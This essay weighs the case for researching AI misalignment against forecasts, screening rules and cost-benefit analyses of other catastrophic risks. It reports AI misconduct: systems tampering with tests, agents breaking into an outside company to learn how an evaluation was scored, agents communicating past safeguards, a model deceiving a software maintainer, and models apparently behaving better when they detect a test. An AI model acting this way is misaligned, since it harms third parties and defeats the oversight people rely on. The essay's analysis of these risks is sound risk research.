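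Some writers estimate natural risks from how long humanity has survived. One formula that Baum discusses puts the annual probability of an event that has not happened in *n* years at 1/(3*n*). Our species is about 200,000 years old, which gives a chance of natural extinction of about 1 in 600,000 a year. Baum objects that this is weak evidence about the collapse of civilisation, because early humans had no power grids or global food trade to lose. The formula is even less useful for new technologies. Nuclear weapons had existed for 77 years when Baum wrote, which gives 0.4% a year. Four years have passed since the release of ChatGPT, which gives about 8%, a figure that reflects only how short the record is.

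A comparison at one level of severity has to use forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* introduced the results of a 2022 tournament for experts and superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting contests. They estimated the chance that each hazard would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. These are the superforecasters' medians:

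| Cause | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 4% |
| AI | 2.1% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and other natural causes except disease | 0.05% |

The tournament's AI specialists put the AI figure at 12%. Both groups answered before the release of ChatGPT.

### Capable systems with unintended aims

Forecasts about "AI" usually cover more than misalignment. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes misalignment from misuse, in which people use AI to do harm, and from systemic risks, such as the concentration of power as AI spreads through society. A misalignment catastrophe requires that developers build capable systems, the systems acquire unintended aims, oversight fails to correct them, and the harm becomes catastrophic.

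Developers are already building capable systems, at least for tasks whose results are easy to check. METR, an independent group that tests AI models, measures software tasks by how long they take human experts. On 8 May 2026 it reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete tasks that take experts about three hours, with an 80% success rate. Less than three weeks earlier, the best figure had been an hour and a half, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

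AI progress on open-ended work is slower. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, report that expert reviewers rejected research papers written by frontier AI agents. They see a growing gap between such work and tasks with a clear test of success. This gap matters because a system that evaded human control for months would have to handle messy situations without a clear test of success.

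There is also direct evidence that AI systems can pursue outcomes nobody intended. The best-understood form of this is specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the literal goal its developers set but defeats their purpose. For example, a system rewarded for passing tests may learn to tamper with them.

Two incidents from July 2026 were more serious. In the first, agents in an OpenAI security evaluation broke into an outside company's systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack and that most seemed to be trying to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation.

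In the second, an Anthropic model attacked a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute and used deception against its maintainer. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that no harm resulted. Its researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The attack rate did not fall, although the model often described such an attack as harmful when they asked about it separately.

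The replay makes it hard to dismiss the conduct as a misunderstanding about what was real. It also suggests that a model's answers to ethical questions do not reliably predict what it will do. But in both incidents the systems were working on tasks people had given them, so the incidents are good evidence of harmful shortcuts and weaker evidence that an AI system could develop a lasting aim of its own, such as gaining power.

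### Whether oversight would fail

Both incidents were also failures of oversight. METR found that about 1,200 agents had been communicating with one another despite OpenAI safeguards meant to keep them apart. The British test is less informative about AI products in ordinary use, because the institute had turned off the model's safeguards against cyber attacks and given it internet access.

People noticed what had happened in both cases and investigated within months. Newer Anthropic models also attacked less often in the institute's replays, so developers may be able to correct this kind of behaviour. But the newer models' output more often included statements that they were being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the models detecting a test, in which case it might not carry over to real use.

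Uuk and colleagues rated loss of control "weakly plausible" based on experiments on systems available up to mid-2025. The later incidents strengthen the evidence because they affected organisations outside the laboratory. But a catastrophe would require oversight to keep failing after people knew about the problem and were trying to shut the system down.

Even some prominent sceptics accept that developers do not know how to make AI systems reliably pursue intended aims. Kapoor (2025) wrote *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* with people behind *AI 2027*, a scenario about the rapid arrival of superhuman AI. They agree that alignment is unsolved and that governments should prevent AI from controlling critical systems on its own.

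### From misconduct to catastrophe

The last step has the least support. Willis and colleagues found little empirical evidence about the likelihood or consequences of AI risk, and little rigorous modelling to compensate for that lack. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* notes that writers seldom explain, step by step, how today's systems could develop into a threat to humanity.

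In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a study that divided reactor accidents into smaller failures, such as a broken valve or an operator's mistake, then estimated the probability of each failure and combined them. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that this method works when engineers can list in advance the ways a system might fail. Nobody can yet make such a list for general-purpose AI, which people use for almost anything, and there is no agreed way to calculate its risks.

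The 2026 incidents were a long way from a catastrophe. To kill a million people, a system would need a means of mass harm, such as a weapon or control over vital infrastructure, and would have to keep going while people tried to stop it. The agents in the OpenAI evaluation could coordinate and break into computers, which would help in such an attempt, but researchers have not observed the other capabilities it would require.

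A made-up example shows why people with the same evidence can reach very different overall estimates. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Sceptic | Worried person |
|---|---|---|
| Developers build capable enough systems this century | 80% | 95% |
| At least one acquires dangerous unintended aims | 20% | 80% |
| Oversight fails to correct it | 5% | 50% |
| The harm becomes catastrophic | 1% | 40% |
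| All four | about 1 in 12,500 | about 15% |

The two people's totals differ by a factor of 1,900, although they nearly agree about the first step. Most of the gap comes from the last two steps, for which they have the least evidence.

### Surveys and forecasts

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), the largest survey of AI researchers, collected 2,778 responses in late 2023, from about 15% of those invited. Some respondents estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and their median answer was 5%. Others estimated the chance that human inability to control AI would cause such an outcome, and their median was 10%. These medians are inconsistent as probabilities, because the first outcome includes the second and so can't be less likely. Depending on the question, between 38%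 and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). One round in 2025 included 277 experts from computer science, industry, economics and think tanks, 58 superforecasters, and 1,022 members of the public (Forecasting Research Institute, *Wave 2*, 2025).

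In May and June 2026 the panel estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives separate results for a slow scenario, in which AI is a capable assistant in 2030, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work by then.

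Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks, including misalignment. The experts gave estimates, read one another's reasons and could then revise their answers. The experts considered one future in which governments and companies continue their existing practices and another in which they also take cost-effective precautions.

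The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt to settle the disagreement through discussion among 22 participants, some worried and others sceptical.

| Source and group | Outcome | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, general question | Extinction or permanent loss of power | None stated | 5% |
| Grace and colleagues, narrower question | The same, because people cannot control AI | None stated | 10% |
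| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | AI kills over 10% of humanity | By 2100 | 2.1% |
| 2022 tournament, AI specialists | AI kills over 10% of humanity | By 2100 | 12% |
| 2026 panel, experts, slow progress | AI kills over 10% of humanity | By 2100 | 2% |
| 2026 panel, experts, rapid progress | AI kills over 10% of humanity | By 2100 | 10% |
| Adversarial collaboration, sceptics | Existential catastrophe from AI | By 2100 | 0.12% |
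| Adversarial collaboration, worried group | Existential catastrophe from AI | By 2100 | 20% |
| Saeri and colleagues, with precautions | Misalignment kills over 1 million people, costs over $100 billion or does comparable harm | By 2030 | 9% (mean) |
| Saeri and colleagues, existing practices | The same | By 2030 | 17% (mean) |

All the figures are medians except those from Saeri and colleagues. Their estimates cover only five years but are among the highest in the table, partly because they use a much lower threshold for catastrophe. For comparison, Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage. The panel's experts put the probability of a catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity by 2030 at 0.08% with slow progress and 1% with rapid progress.

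The format may also have raised the estimates. Respondents divided their probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, so someone who had no idea and spread it evenly would give catastrophe 20%. On average, respondents gave catastrophe at least 5% for each of the 24 risks, even with precautions.

Combining the panel's slow and rapid figures into a single estimate requires the probability of each scenario. The panel's 23% figure for rapid progress by 2030 is not such a probability, because panellists were forecasting what share of the panel would later say that the rapid scenario best matched the state of AI. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), critics pointed this out and the institute corrected its report.

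Averages also hide how much individuals disagree. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from differences between people, and the other half from each person's own uncertainty. In the adversarial collaboration, neither side changed its forecasts much. The participants looked for questions that would soon be answered and bring the two sides closer, but one of the best they found was expected to narrow the 20-point gap by only about 1 percentage point. Much of their disagreement is about timing. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would do severe damage to humanity, and the worried group gave 40%.

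### How the forecasters have done

In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which checked the 2022 forecasts against events. Both the superforecasters and the specialists had underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that occurred, and the specialists 24.6%, according to a summary in Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*.

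The newer panel made a similar mistake. In spring 2026, the median expert expected the best model to complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80% success by the end of the year. The Mythos preview reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

These results are a reason to put more weight on the panel's estimates for rapid progress, which are five times as high as those for slow progress by 2100. They also favour the AI specialists over the superforecasters on the speed of progress. But someone who is right about how quickly AI improves may still be wrong about whether people will keep it under control, and no forecast of a global AI catastrophe has been tested.

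Smaller disasters may provide some evidence sooner. The panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050, AI would drive an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Forecasters thought the most likely causes were cyber attacks and errors in critical infrastructure. If such an event happened, investigators could study how the failure began and why people did not stop it earlier.

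### Why sceptics distrust the probabilities

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on any of these numbers. In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they consider three ways to estimate a probability:

- **Counting similar past events.** Insurers do this for car accidents, but no past event is similar enough to an AI catastrophe.
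- **Calculating from a well-tested theory.** Physics can predict the path of an asteroid, but no comparable theory predicts what advanced AI will do.
- **Relying on the judgment of forecasters.** This is the only option left, and nobody can check whether forecasters are good at judging rare disasters.

Even forecasters with excellent records can greatly overestimate very small probabilities without the error showing in their results. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of a series of disasters whose true probability is 1 in 10,000. After 100 independent questions without a disaster, the forecasts still look reasonable, because there would be no disaster 37% of the time even if 1% were correct. It takes about 300 questions to bring that figure down to 5%. Tournaments do not contain hundreds of questions about global catastrophes that resolve within a few years.

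The objection is strong against anyone who treats 2% and 10% as measurements, but it also applies to other hazards. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, notes that every route to extinction involves events that have been very improbable in the past or have never happened. Estimates for nuclear war vary as widely as those for AI. Nuclear war differs in that governments have built and tested the weapons, so their direct effects are well understood.

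Narayanan and Kapoor extended their case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world because people and organisations adopted them slowly. Adoption is slowest where mistakes can kill people. A hospital or an electricity company would want to see an AI system work reliably on less important tasks before giving it control, and a system with dangerous tendencies would probably fail long before then. They call catastrophic misalignment speculative, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that further research could help establish whether it is.

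This argument works well against stories in which somebody gives an untested machine control of a factory or an army. It is weaker if systems behave better when they recognise a test, as the UK AI Security Institute's results suggest they might. A system could then perform reliably for years on minor tasks and still be dangerous in a more important role.

### Growth and institutions

Other sceptics doubt that AI will become powerful as quickly as the worst scenarios require. Many of these scenarios assume that an AI system will improve itself, that the improved version will do so faster, and that its abilities will soon far exceed people's. The philosopher Thorstad objects in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that research usually gets harder as people use up the easy ideas. For example, doubling the number of components on a computer chip takes about 18 times as many researchers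 as it did in the early 1970s. Progress may also have to wait for slow steps such as manufacturing, hardware has physical limits, and large increases in computing power have often produced only modest gains in performance.

Suppose each improvement makes an AI system 10% faster at research. If each improvement takes 20% more work than the last, it takes 1.2/1.1, or about 1.09, times as long, and progress slows down. If each takes only 5% more work, it takes about 0.95 times as long, and progress speeds up. Even an endless series of improvements would then take only 22 times as long as the first one, unless something else slowed it down. The outcome depends on a small difference in how fast the required work grows, which nobody has measured reliably for AI research.

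Thorstad's objections are reasons to think a sudden intelligence explosion is less likely. They are weaker reasons to dismiss a catastrophe involving systems only as capable as skilled people, since developers can run many copies at once. The OpenAI incident involved hundreds of agents, none of which needed superhuman intelligence to take part.

In November 2026 Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan presented a version of the sceptical view in which they expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they think the pace of social change will depend more on how quickly people and organisations adapt than on AI's abilities. For example, AI might discover drugs much faster, but each drug would still have to go through clinical trials. They regard alignment as only one of many defences and call resilience, society's ability to withstand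 and recover from harm, the most neglected.

If they are right, people would have more time to notice failures, and one misaligned system would find it harder to do catastrophic damage. This matters most for the last two steps, which have the least evidence. But the argument depends on institutions keeping their safeguards when removing them would be profitable. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study ranked competition between developers among the five most severe AI risks, because a company that slows down for safety bears the loss alone while everyone shares the benefit. Kapoor calls for governments to keep AI from controlling critical systems, which suggests that he does not expect companies to hold back unless forced to.

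## Which rules would exclude AI misalignment, and what else they would exclude

Many sceptics about AI risk accept that pandemics and asteroids deserve research. A screening rule supports their position only if it rejects AI misalignment and keeps most of the six accepted hazards. Some rules do both, but most of these require evidence that people also lacked about nuclear weapons when research on them began. The others reject AI misalignment only if one estimates its risk to be far lower than most forecasters do.

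The table gives each rule in the form that best supports excluding AI misalignment. The last column shows the effect of amending the rule to restore the hazards it drops or fix another fault.

| Rule | AI misalignment | Accepted hazards it also drops | Effect of an amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability cutoff of 1 in 10,000 per century | Out if the risk is 1 in 12,500, in at the published medians | Asteroid impact | Exempting well-measured risks restores asteroids and changes nothing for AI |
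| A disaster of the same kind has already happened | Out | None today, but nuclear war before 1945 | Accepting smaller incidents lets AI in |
| Specialists accept every step to mass deaths | Out, because the last two steps are in dispute | None today | Accepting a partly tested mechanism lets AI in |
| Experts agree on the probability | Out | Nuclear war | Requiring agreement only that the event is possible restores nuclear war and keeps AI out |
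| Data or theory supports the probability | Out | Nuclear war, engineered pandemics, arguably extreme climate change | Accepting near misses restores the first two, with AI a borderline case |
| Opposite possibilities cancel | Out | Nuclear war, reactor accidents, possibly all six | Comparing the evidence on each side restores them and lets AI in |
| Each researcher has a one-in-a-million chance of making the difference | Out for an average researcher | Asteroid impact, pandemics | Judging whole programmes restores them, and lets AI in unless the risk is very low |
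| Benefits exceed costs | Depends on the risk and on how well the money works | None if a cheap remedy exists | None needed |

### Cutoffs on probability and influence

A fair probability cutoff compares hazards at the same severity. The 2022 superforecasters' estimates allow this because they all concern the death of more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. A cutoff of 2.5% would exclude AI, at 2.1%, but it would also exclude every other cause in that forecast except nuclear war, at 4%. It would exclude reactor accidents too, since they could not kill that many people.

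A sceptic therefore needs a much lower estimate, such as the hypothetical sceptic's 1 in 12,500 this century. A cutoff of 1 in 10,000 would then exclude AI misalignment and keep supervolcanic eruptions, but it would also exclude asteroid impacts, at about 1 in 100,000. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* gives an even lower figure for a "planet killer" asteroid, between 1 in 1 million and 1 in 10 million per century. If the sceptic also lowered the chance that an uncontrolled system does catastrophic harm from 1% to 0.1%, the AI total would fall to 1 in 125,000. A cutoff just above that figure would exclude AI misalignment and keep the more common asteroid impacts, but the result would depend on changing one estimate for which there is very little evidence.

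A reader commenting on the same essay suggests exempting small probabilities that rest on well-understood evidence. This would keep asteroids in, because astronomers have counted them, and still exclude AI at a probability of 1 in 12,500. The amendment is principled, but it doesn't help a sceptic whose opponents start from 2.1%. The essay's author would rather reduce a poorly supported estimate and then treat the result like any other number. Bringing 2.1% below 1 in 10,000 would take a more than 210-fold reduction. A sceptic can argue for a reduction that large, but the argument would be about AI, and the cutoff would add little to it.

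Another rule sets a minimum chance that one contribution makes the difference. In the earlier example with a 1-in-100 risk, each of 10,000 researchers had a 1-in-10-million chance, so a minimum of one in a million would exclude them. It would also exclude work on accepted hazards, where the chances are even lower. Francis reports Kosonen's calculation that $10,000 spent on asteroid detection lowers the chance of extinction this century by 1 in 33,000 trillion, while the same sum spent on pandemic prevention lowers it by 1 in 50 trillion. At those rates, even a $6 million career would have about a 1-in-55-trillion chance of preventing extinction by an asteroid and a 1-in-83-billion chance of preventing it by a pandemic.

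The obvious fix is to apply the probability floor to a whole programme's chance of preventing a disaster. Finding and deflecting 90% of large asteroids would have about a 1-in-110,000 chance of preventing one this century. A programme that removed a tenth of the AI risk estimated by the sceptic would have a 1-in-125,000 chance. A floor between these numbers would allow the asteroid programme and exclude the AI one, but nobody would choose it unless they had already decided to exclude AI.

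### Demands for evidence

Rules about evidence exclude AI misalignment more convincingly. Under one such rule, a funder studies a hazard only if a disaster of the same kind has already happened. All six accepted hazards pass, given influenza, Chernobyl, the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the geological record of impacts, eruptions and warming. AI misalignment fails because the AI incidents of July 2026 were not disasters.

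This is a success for exclusion, but it depends on when the funder applies the rule. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that a chain reaction in uranium might lead to extremely powerful bombs. Nobody had produced such a chain reaction, and the rule would have excluded research into the danger until the bombs fell on Japan. It would also have excluded the 1975 American study of reactor accidents, eleven years before Chernobyl. A funder could relax the rule to accept smaller incidents that show part of the danger, but then the July 2026 incidents would make research into AI misalignment eligible too.

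A similar rule requires that the cause already exist. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, call their AI estimates "the most speculative" of the three they use because, when they wrote, nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens existed but human-level AI did not. This rule could also exclude the next severe pandemic, since the virus that causes it may not exist yet. If the existence of similar viruses is enough to satisfy the rule, the existence of similar AI systems should be too.

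A rule that specialists must accept every step leading to mass deaths would also exclude AI misalignment, because they disagree about whether oversight would keep failing and whether the harm would become catastrophic. The accepted hazards would pass, since scientists know how bombs, viruses and radiation kill. If the rule also required specialists to accept every step leading to the collapse of civilisation, nuclear war might not pass, because scientists still dispute nuclear winter.

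The earlier steps in the mechanism for AI misalignment have better support. Shulman and Thornley describe a system that paused Tetris forever to avoid losing. Another learned to win a video game by reaching a coin at the right-hand end. When the coin was somewhere else, it could still get around but kept heading right, so it had learned a different goal from the intended one. A rule that allows a mechanism with some tested steps and some open ones would admit AI misalignment today, as it would have admitted ozone loss in 1974.

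A rule requiring expert agreement excludes different risks depending on what the experts must agree about. If they must agree on the probability, the rule excludes nuclear war as well as AI misalignment. Shulman and Thornley collect estimates that include 5% for full-scale war over a century, 11% for a thermonuclear war before 2070, and 0.02% to 0.5% a year for a war arising from a Cuban-style crisis. If experts need only agree that the event is possible, nuclear war passes and AI misalignment fails, since some specialists call loss of control implausible. But then a few dissenters can block a study that might prove them right or wrong. Agreement that a question is open is more useful to a research funder. AI misalignment meets that standard, because even Narayanan and Kapoor think further research could help establish whether the risk is zero.

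Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to rely only on probabilities that past cases or a tested theory can justify. Their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* accepts estimates for asteroids, because astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts and use data from nuclear weapons tests to calculate what a large one would do. It says these methods do not carry over to other existential risks. If used to screen research, the rule would therefore exclude AI misalignment, nuclear war and engineered pandemics, and arguably extreme climate change, which depends on future emissions. Supervolcanoes, natural pandemics and reactor accidents would pass because there are records of past events.

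An analyst could also accept estimates based on near misses, such as the Cuban Missile Crisis and laboratory leaks. The rule would then include nuclear war and engineered pandemics again. It might also include AI misalignment, depending on how close to catastrophe an incident must come, but the July 2026 incidents came nowhere close to killing millions. Nuclear estimates also require judgment, however, because the historical record gives the number of crises but not how likely a crisis is to end in war. AI estimates require more judgment, but the difference is one of degree.

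Narayanan and Kapoor object to policies that limit people's freedom, such as restrictions on releasing AI models openly, when the justification is a number that reasonable people can reject. They do not offer this rule as a research screen, and they neither object to academic forecasting nor want governments to do nothing. A product manager at the forecasting website Metaculus replies in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that explicit probabilities let people track who predicts AI progress well. This is a weak defence of catastrophe forecasts, because a forecaster can have a good record overall and still greatly overestimate rare events. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay made the better objection that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident in the essay's claim that restrictions would increase it.

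### Setting one catastrophe against another

Some writers argue that an equal and opposite danger cancels out the risk from AI. Leben, in *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager*, treats human extinction as an infinite loss. AI might destroy humanity, but humanity might also die out because it never built an AI capable of saving it. Leben argues that if both are plausible, the infinite losses cancel and the decision depends on AI's ordinary benefits. He suggests that a particle collider creating a black hole may be too implausible to count.

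Leben applies the same reasoning to nuclear weapons, which may have prevented large wars by deterrence, although he does not defend that claim. The harm from reactor accidents would likewise be offset by the coal deaths that nuclear power could prevent. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, points out that any effort to secure a long happy future also raises the chance of a long miserable one. His examples of extinction risks are a meteor strike and nuclear war, so a rule that let good and bad possibilities cancel freely could exclude work on every accepted hazard.

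The losses cancel only because Leben treats them as infinite. If the loss is 8 billion lives, a 1% chance that AI kills everyone amounts to 80 million expected deaths, while a 0.1% chance that everyone dies for lack of AI amounts to 8 million. A rule that compared the evidence on each side would no longer exclude the accepted hazards, but it would no longer exclude AI misalignment either. Leben's argument is also about whether to build AI, and anyone who thinks humanity needs advanced AI to survive has a strong reason to find out whether it will do what people want.

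### Ranking observable harms above speculative ones

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, proposes a rule for this dispute. He places job losses, biased output and the concentration of power in Level 1 (observable risks) and misaligned superintelligence in Level 2 (speculative risks). His table rates each risk by its evidence, how soon it might happen, how tractable it is and what harm it does now. Misalignment gets "near-zero" for tractability and "none observed" for current impact. He concludes that governments should turn to the Level 1 risks.

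Current impact is a poor test for the accepted hazards. Nuclear war, asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions are causing no harm now, so all three would move towards Level 2. Supervolcanoes would also score poorly on tractability, because nobody knows how to stop an eruption. El Louadi could restore these hazards by letting strong evidence make up for a lack of current harm, but his proposal would then work like the other evidence rules and would have excluded nuclear weapons in 1939.

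El Louadi also applies his standards unevenly. He counts job losses as observable because more than 300 million jobs are "at risk", but that figure is a forecast. Elsewhere he puts ordinary alignment difficulties in Level 1 and calls them highly tractable. His ranking therefore supports research into why existing systems depart from their developers' intentions, and it excludes only work on superintelligence. The July 2026 incidents, about eight months after he wrote, would also belong in Level 1, though they involved neither a superintelligence nor any deaths.

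One of his arguments is that nobody has seen an intelligence explosion in the 60 years since the mathematician I. J. Good described one. This is some evidence against the idea, but it is weaker than it seems, because for most of that time no machine could do any AI research. Nobody should have expected an explosion then, just as nobody should have expected a reactor accident before anyone had built a reactor.

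He also claims that speculative risks divert money from present harms. His example is the rise in annual AI research and development spending from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. Those figures cover AI development in general, so they cannot show that misalignment research takes money from work on bias. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) call this claim the "Distraction Argument" in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. They find no evidence that talk of existential risk caused the surge in AI investment, and think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. They add that more investment could pay for work on both current and future problems.

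A funder with a fixed budget may reasonably put present harms first. This ranks misalignment second but doesn't exclude it. If the best studies of bias are already funded, additional money might do more good in a study of oversight.

### Seat belts and reactor safety

Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, argues that it is difficult to undermine the case for work on extinction risks without also undermining the case for seat belts, voting and safer nuclear reactors. He cites models in which one more researcher has between a 1-in-10,000 and a 1-in-100-million chance of averting an AI catastrophe. For comparison, one vote has about a 1-in-10-million chance of deciding an American presidential election.

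The argument works well against rules that consider only the size of a probability. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* discusses a similar comparison, in which a driver has about a one-in-a-million chance of dying for every 500 miles. Under a rule that ignores such chances, the driver could leave the seat belt off. Defenders of the rule can reply that the trips should be added up, since over 500,000 miles the chance reaches about 1 in 1,000. Adding up the risks also keeps the rule from excluding work on reactor safety. If each of 440 reactors has a 1-in-100,000 annual chance of core damage, the chance of at least one such accident in a century is about 36%. But researchers' small chances of preventing an AI catastrophe also add up, provided that their programme could work at all.

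Kokotajlo's argument is much weaker against rules about evidence. About 41,000 people die on American roads each year, so researchers can measure what seat belts do. Reactor engineers can test valves and pumps. A rule that requires data of this kind excludes most AI catastrophe research but not research on seat belts or reactor safety. Kokotajlo maintains that AI safety research also has some evidence and expert support, but it has far less than those fields do.

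Seat belts also save a fairly predictable number of people every year, whereas work against a single catastrophe either prevents it or does not. A funder who paid only for predictable benefits could keep seat belts and reject AI research, but would also have to reject asteroid defence, supervolcano research and efforts to prevent nuclear war. Kokotajlo's argument would be stronger if he compared AI with these hazards instead of with seat belts.

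### What the cost-benefit studies find

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis needs no special rule for small probabilities or new kinds of danger. Shulman and Thornley apply it to a package of measures the US government could take against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They count only catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people, and they place no value on future generations in their calculation.

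1. They start from Toby Ord's estimates for the next century, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. Together these give a risk of about 17%, or 1.85% per decade.
2. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.
3. A catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's population, so the package saves at least 181,500 American lives on average.
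4. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, which still exceeds the cost.

Shulman and Thornley consider a reduction of 0.5 percentage points more realistic. If each life is valued at $11.8 million and the discount rate is 3%, the benefits of that reduction are more than 20 times the cost. But both reductions are their judgments, unsupported by any trial or past programme.

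About 94% of the costs they itemise are for preventing pandemics, and at most $10 billion is for AI, so the package could pass even if AI were harmless. On their cautious assumptions, spending $10 billion on AI alone breaks even if it lowers the decade's risk by about 1 in 65,000. If the money could remove a tenth of the risk, the risk would have to be at least 1 in 6,500 per decade for the spending to break even. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration gave AI a 0.12% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100. Spread evenly, that is about 1 in 6,400 per decade, almost exactly the break-even point. The made-up sceptic's estimate of 1 in 12,500 per century is clearly too low to pass.

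Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, considers only existential risk from AI, including misuse by people. He begins with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of its GDP to limit a disease with a mortality rate of roughly 0.3%. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US GDP per person.

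In Jones's main case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and it would take a whole year's GDP to remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, even if he places no value on future generations. Jones also ran 10 million simulations in which the initial risk ranged from zero to 2% and the other assumptions varied. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the simulations and zero in 33.1%.

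The strongest cost-benefit support for sceptics comes from the cases where Jones's model puts optimal spending at zero. By his approximate formula, spending is worthwhile in the main case only if the risk exceeds about a third of 1% over the decade. AI specialists in the 2022 tournament gave a median of 3% for extinction by 2100, or about 0.38% per decade, slightly above that level. The superforecasters' median was 0.38% for the whole period, or about 0.05% per decade, which is so far below it that a government that believed them could use the model to justify spending nothing.

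That conclusion also depends on the assumption that even the first dollars spent reduce the risk very little. In the model, spending 1% of a year's American GDP, roughly $290 billion, removes only about 0.7% of the removable risk. A government that assumed the same about asteroids would have rejected the first search, which was cheap and removed most of the expected deaths. Jones's model is therefore a reason to reject large, ineffective programmes, but it does not cover a cheap study that might find a better remedy.

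*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) criticises work like Jones's for assuming that a misaligned superintelligence would harm people, when its incentives might favour helping them. If only one such system in ten would be dangerous, the 1% risk in Jones's main case would fall to 0.1%, and the best level of spending would again be zero.

### Where exclusion works best

Sceptics have a much stronger case against costly restrictions than against research. In a separate set of slides, Jones (2025) considers whether to develop AI if it would speed up economic growth but might kill everyone. Under one common assumption about how people value extra consumption, they should accept a 33% risk of extinction. If extra consumption loses its value faster, the acceptable risk falls to 2% or less, but it rises to about 25% if AI would also halve death rates.

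Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find an even wider range of acceptable risks. In their example, AI raises growth to 30% a year but might cause immediate extinction. The largest acceptable risk of extinction is about 45% if they set their measure of risk aversion at 1, 0.28% at 1.5, and 1 in 87,000 at 2. They still conclude that society should invest heavily in safety research under a wide range of assumptions, so people who disagree about stopping AI can still agree about studying it.

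Legal scholars disagree in a similar way about regulation. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes the law professor John McGinnis, who sees "an overwhelming case" against current regulation of AI for existential risks because it would delay great benefits. Sunstein's catastrophe principle, by contrast, would allow a large margin of safety. Studying misalignment delays few of the benefits McGinnis is concerned about.

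Separating extinction from lesser disasters also helps the case for exclusion. The superforecasters gave extinction a 0.38% chance, less than a fifth of the 2.1% they gave the death of a tenth of humanity. A funder could refuse any proposal that matters only if AI kills everyone. Applied evenly, that rule would also exclude research on reactor accidents and on most pandemics and eruptions, which humanity would survive. It would exclude little AI research in practice, because a method for keeping a system under control could prevent both kinds of disaster.

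The value of adding a researcher also depends on how many people already work on the hazard. Suppose again that 10,000 researchers would remove a tenth of the AI risk, at $6 million per career, but now assume that each doubling of the workforce removes the same additional share. Early researchers then achieve far more than later ones. The table shows how many researchers a funder should support before the next one costs more than $2 million per expected life saved, counting only the 8 billion people now alive.

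| Risk this century | Researchers worth funding |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 290,000 |
| 1 in 12,500 | about 2,300 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 290 |
| 1 in 1 million | about 29 |

Even if the probability of catastrophe from AI misalignment is one in a million, the first few researchers are a good investment, but the ten-thousandth is a very poor one. Somebody with that estimate could fairly refuse to fund more researchers because the field already has enough. The first few are worth funding only if they can make some progress. If the problem were impossible to study until more advanced systems existed, the funder should wait.

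### Hazards that almost everyone rejects

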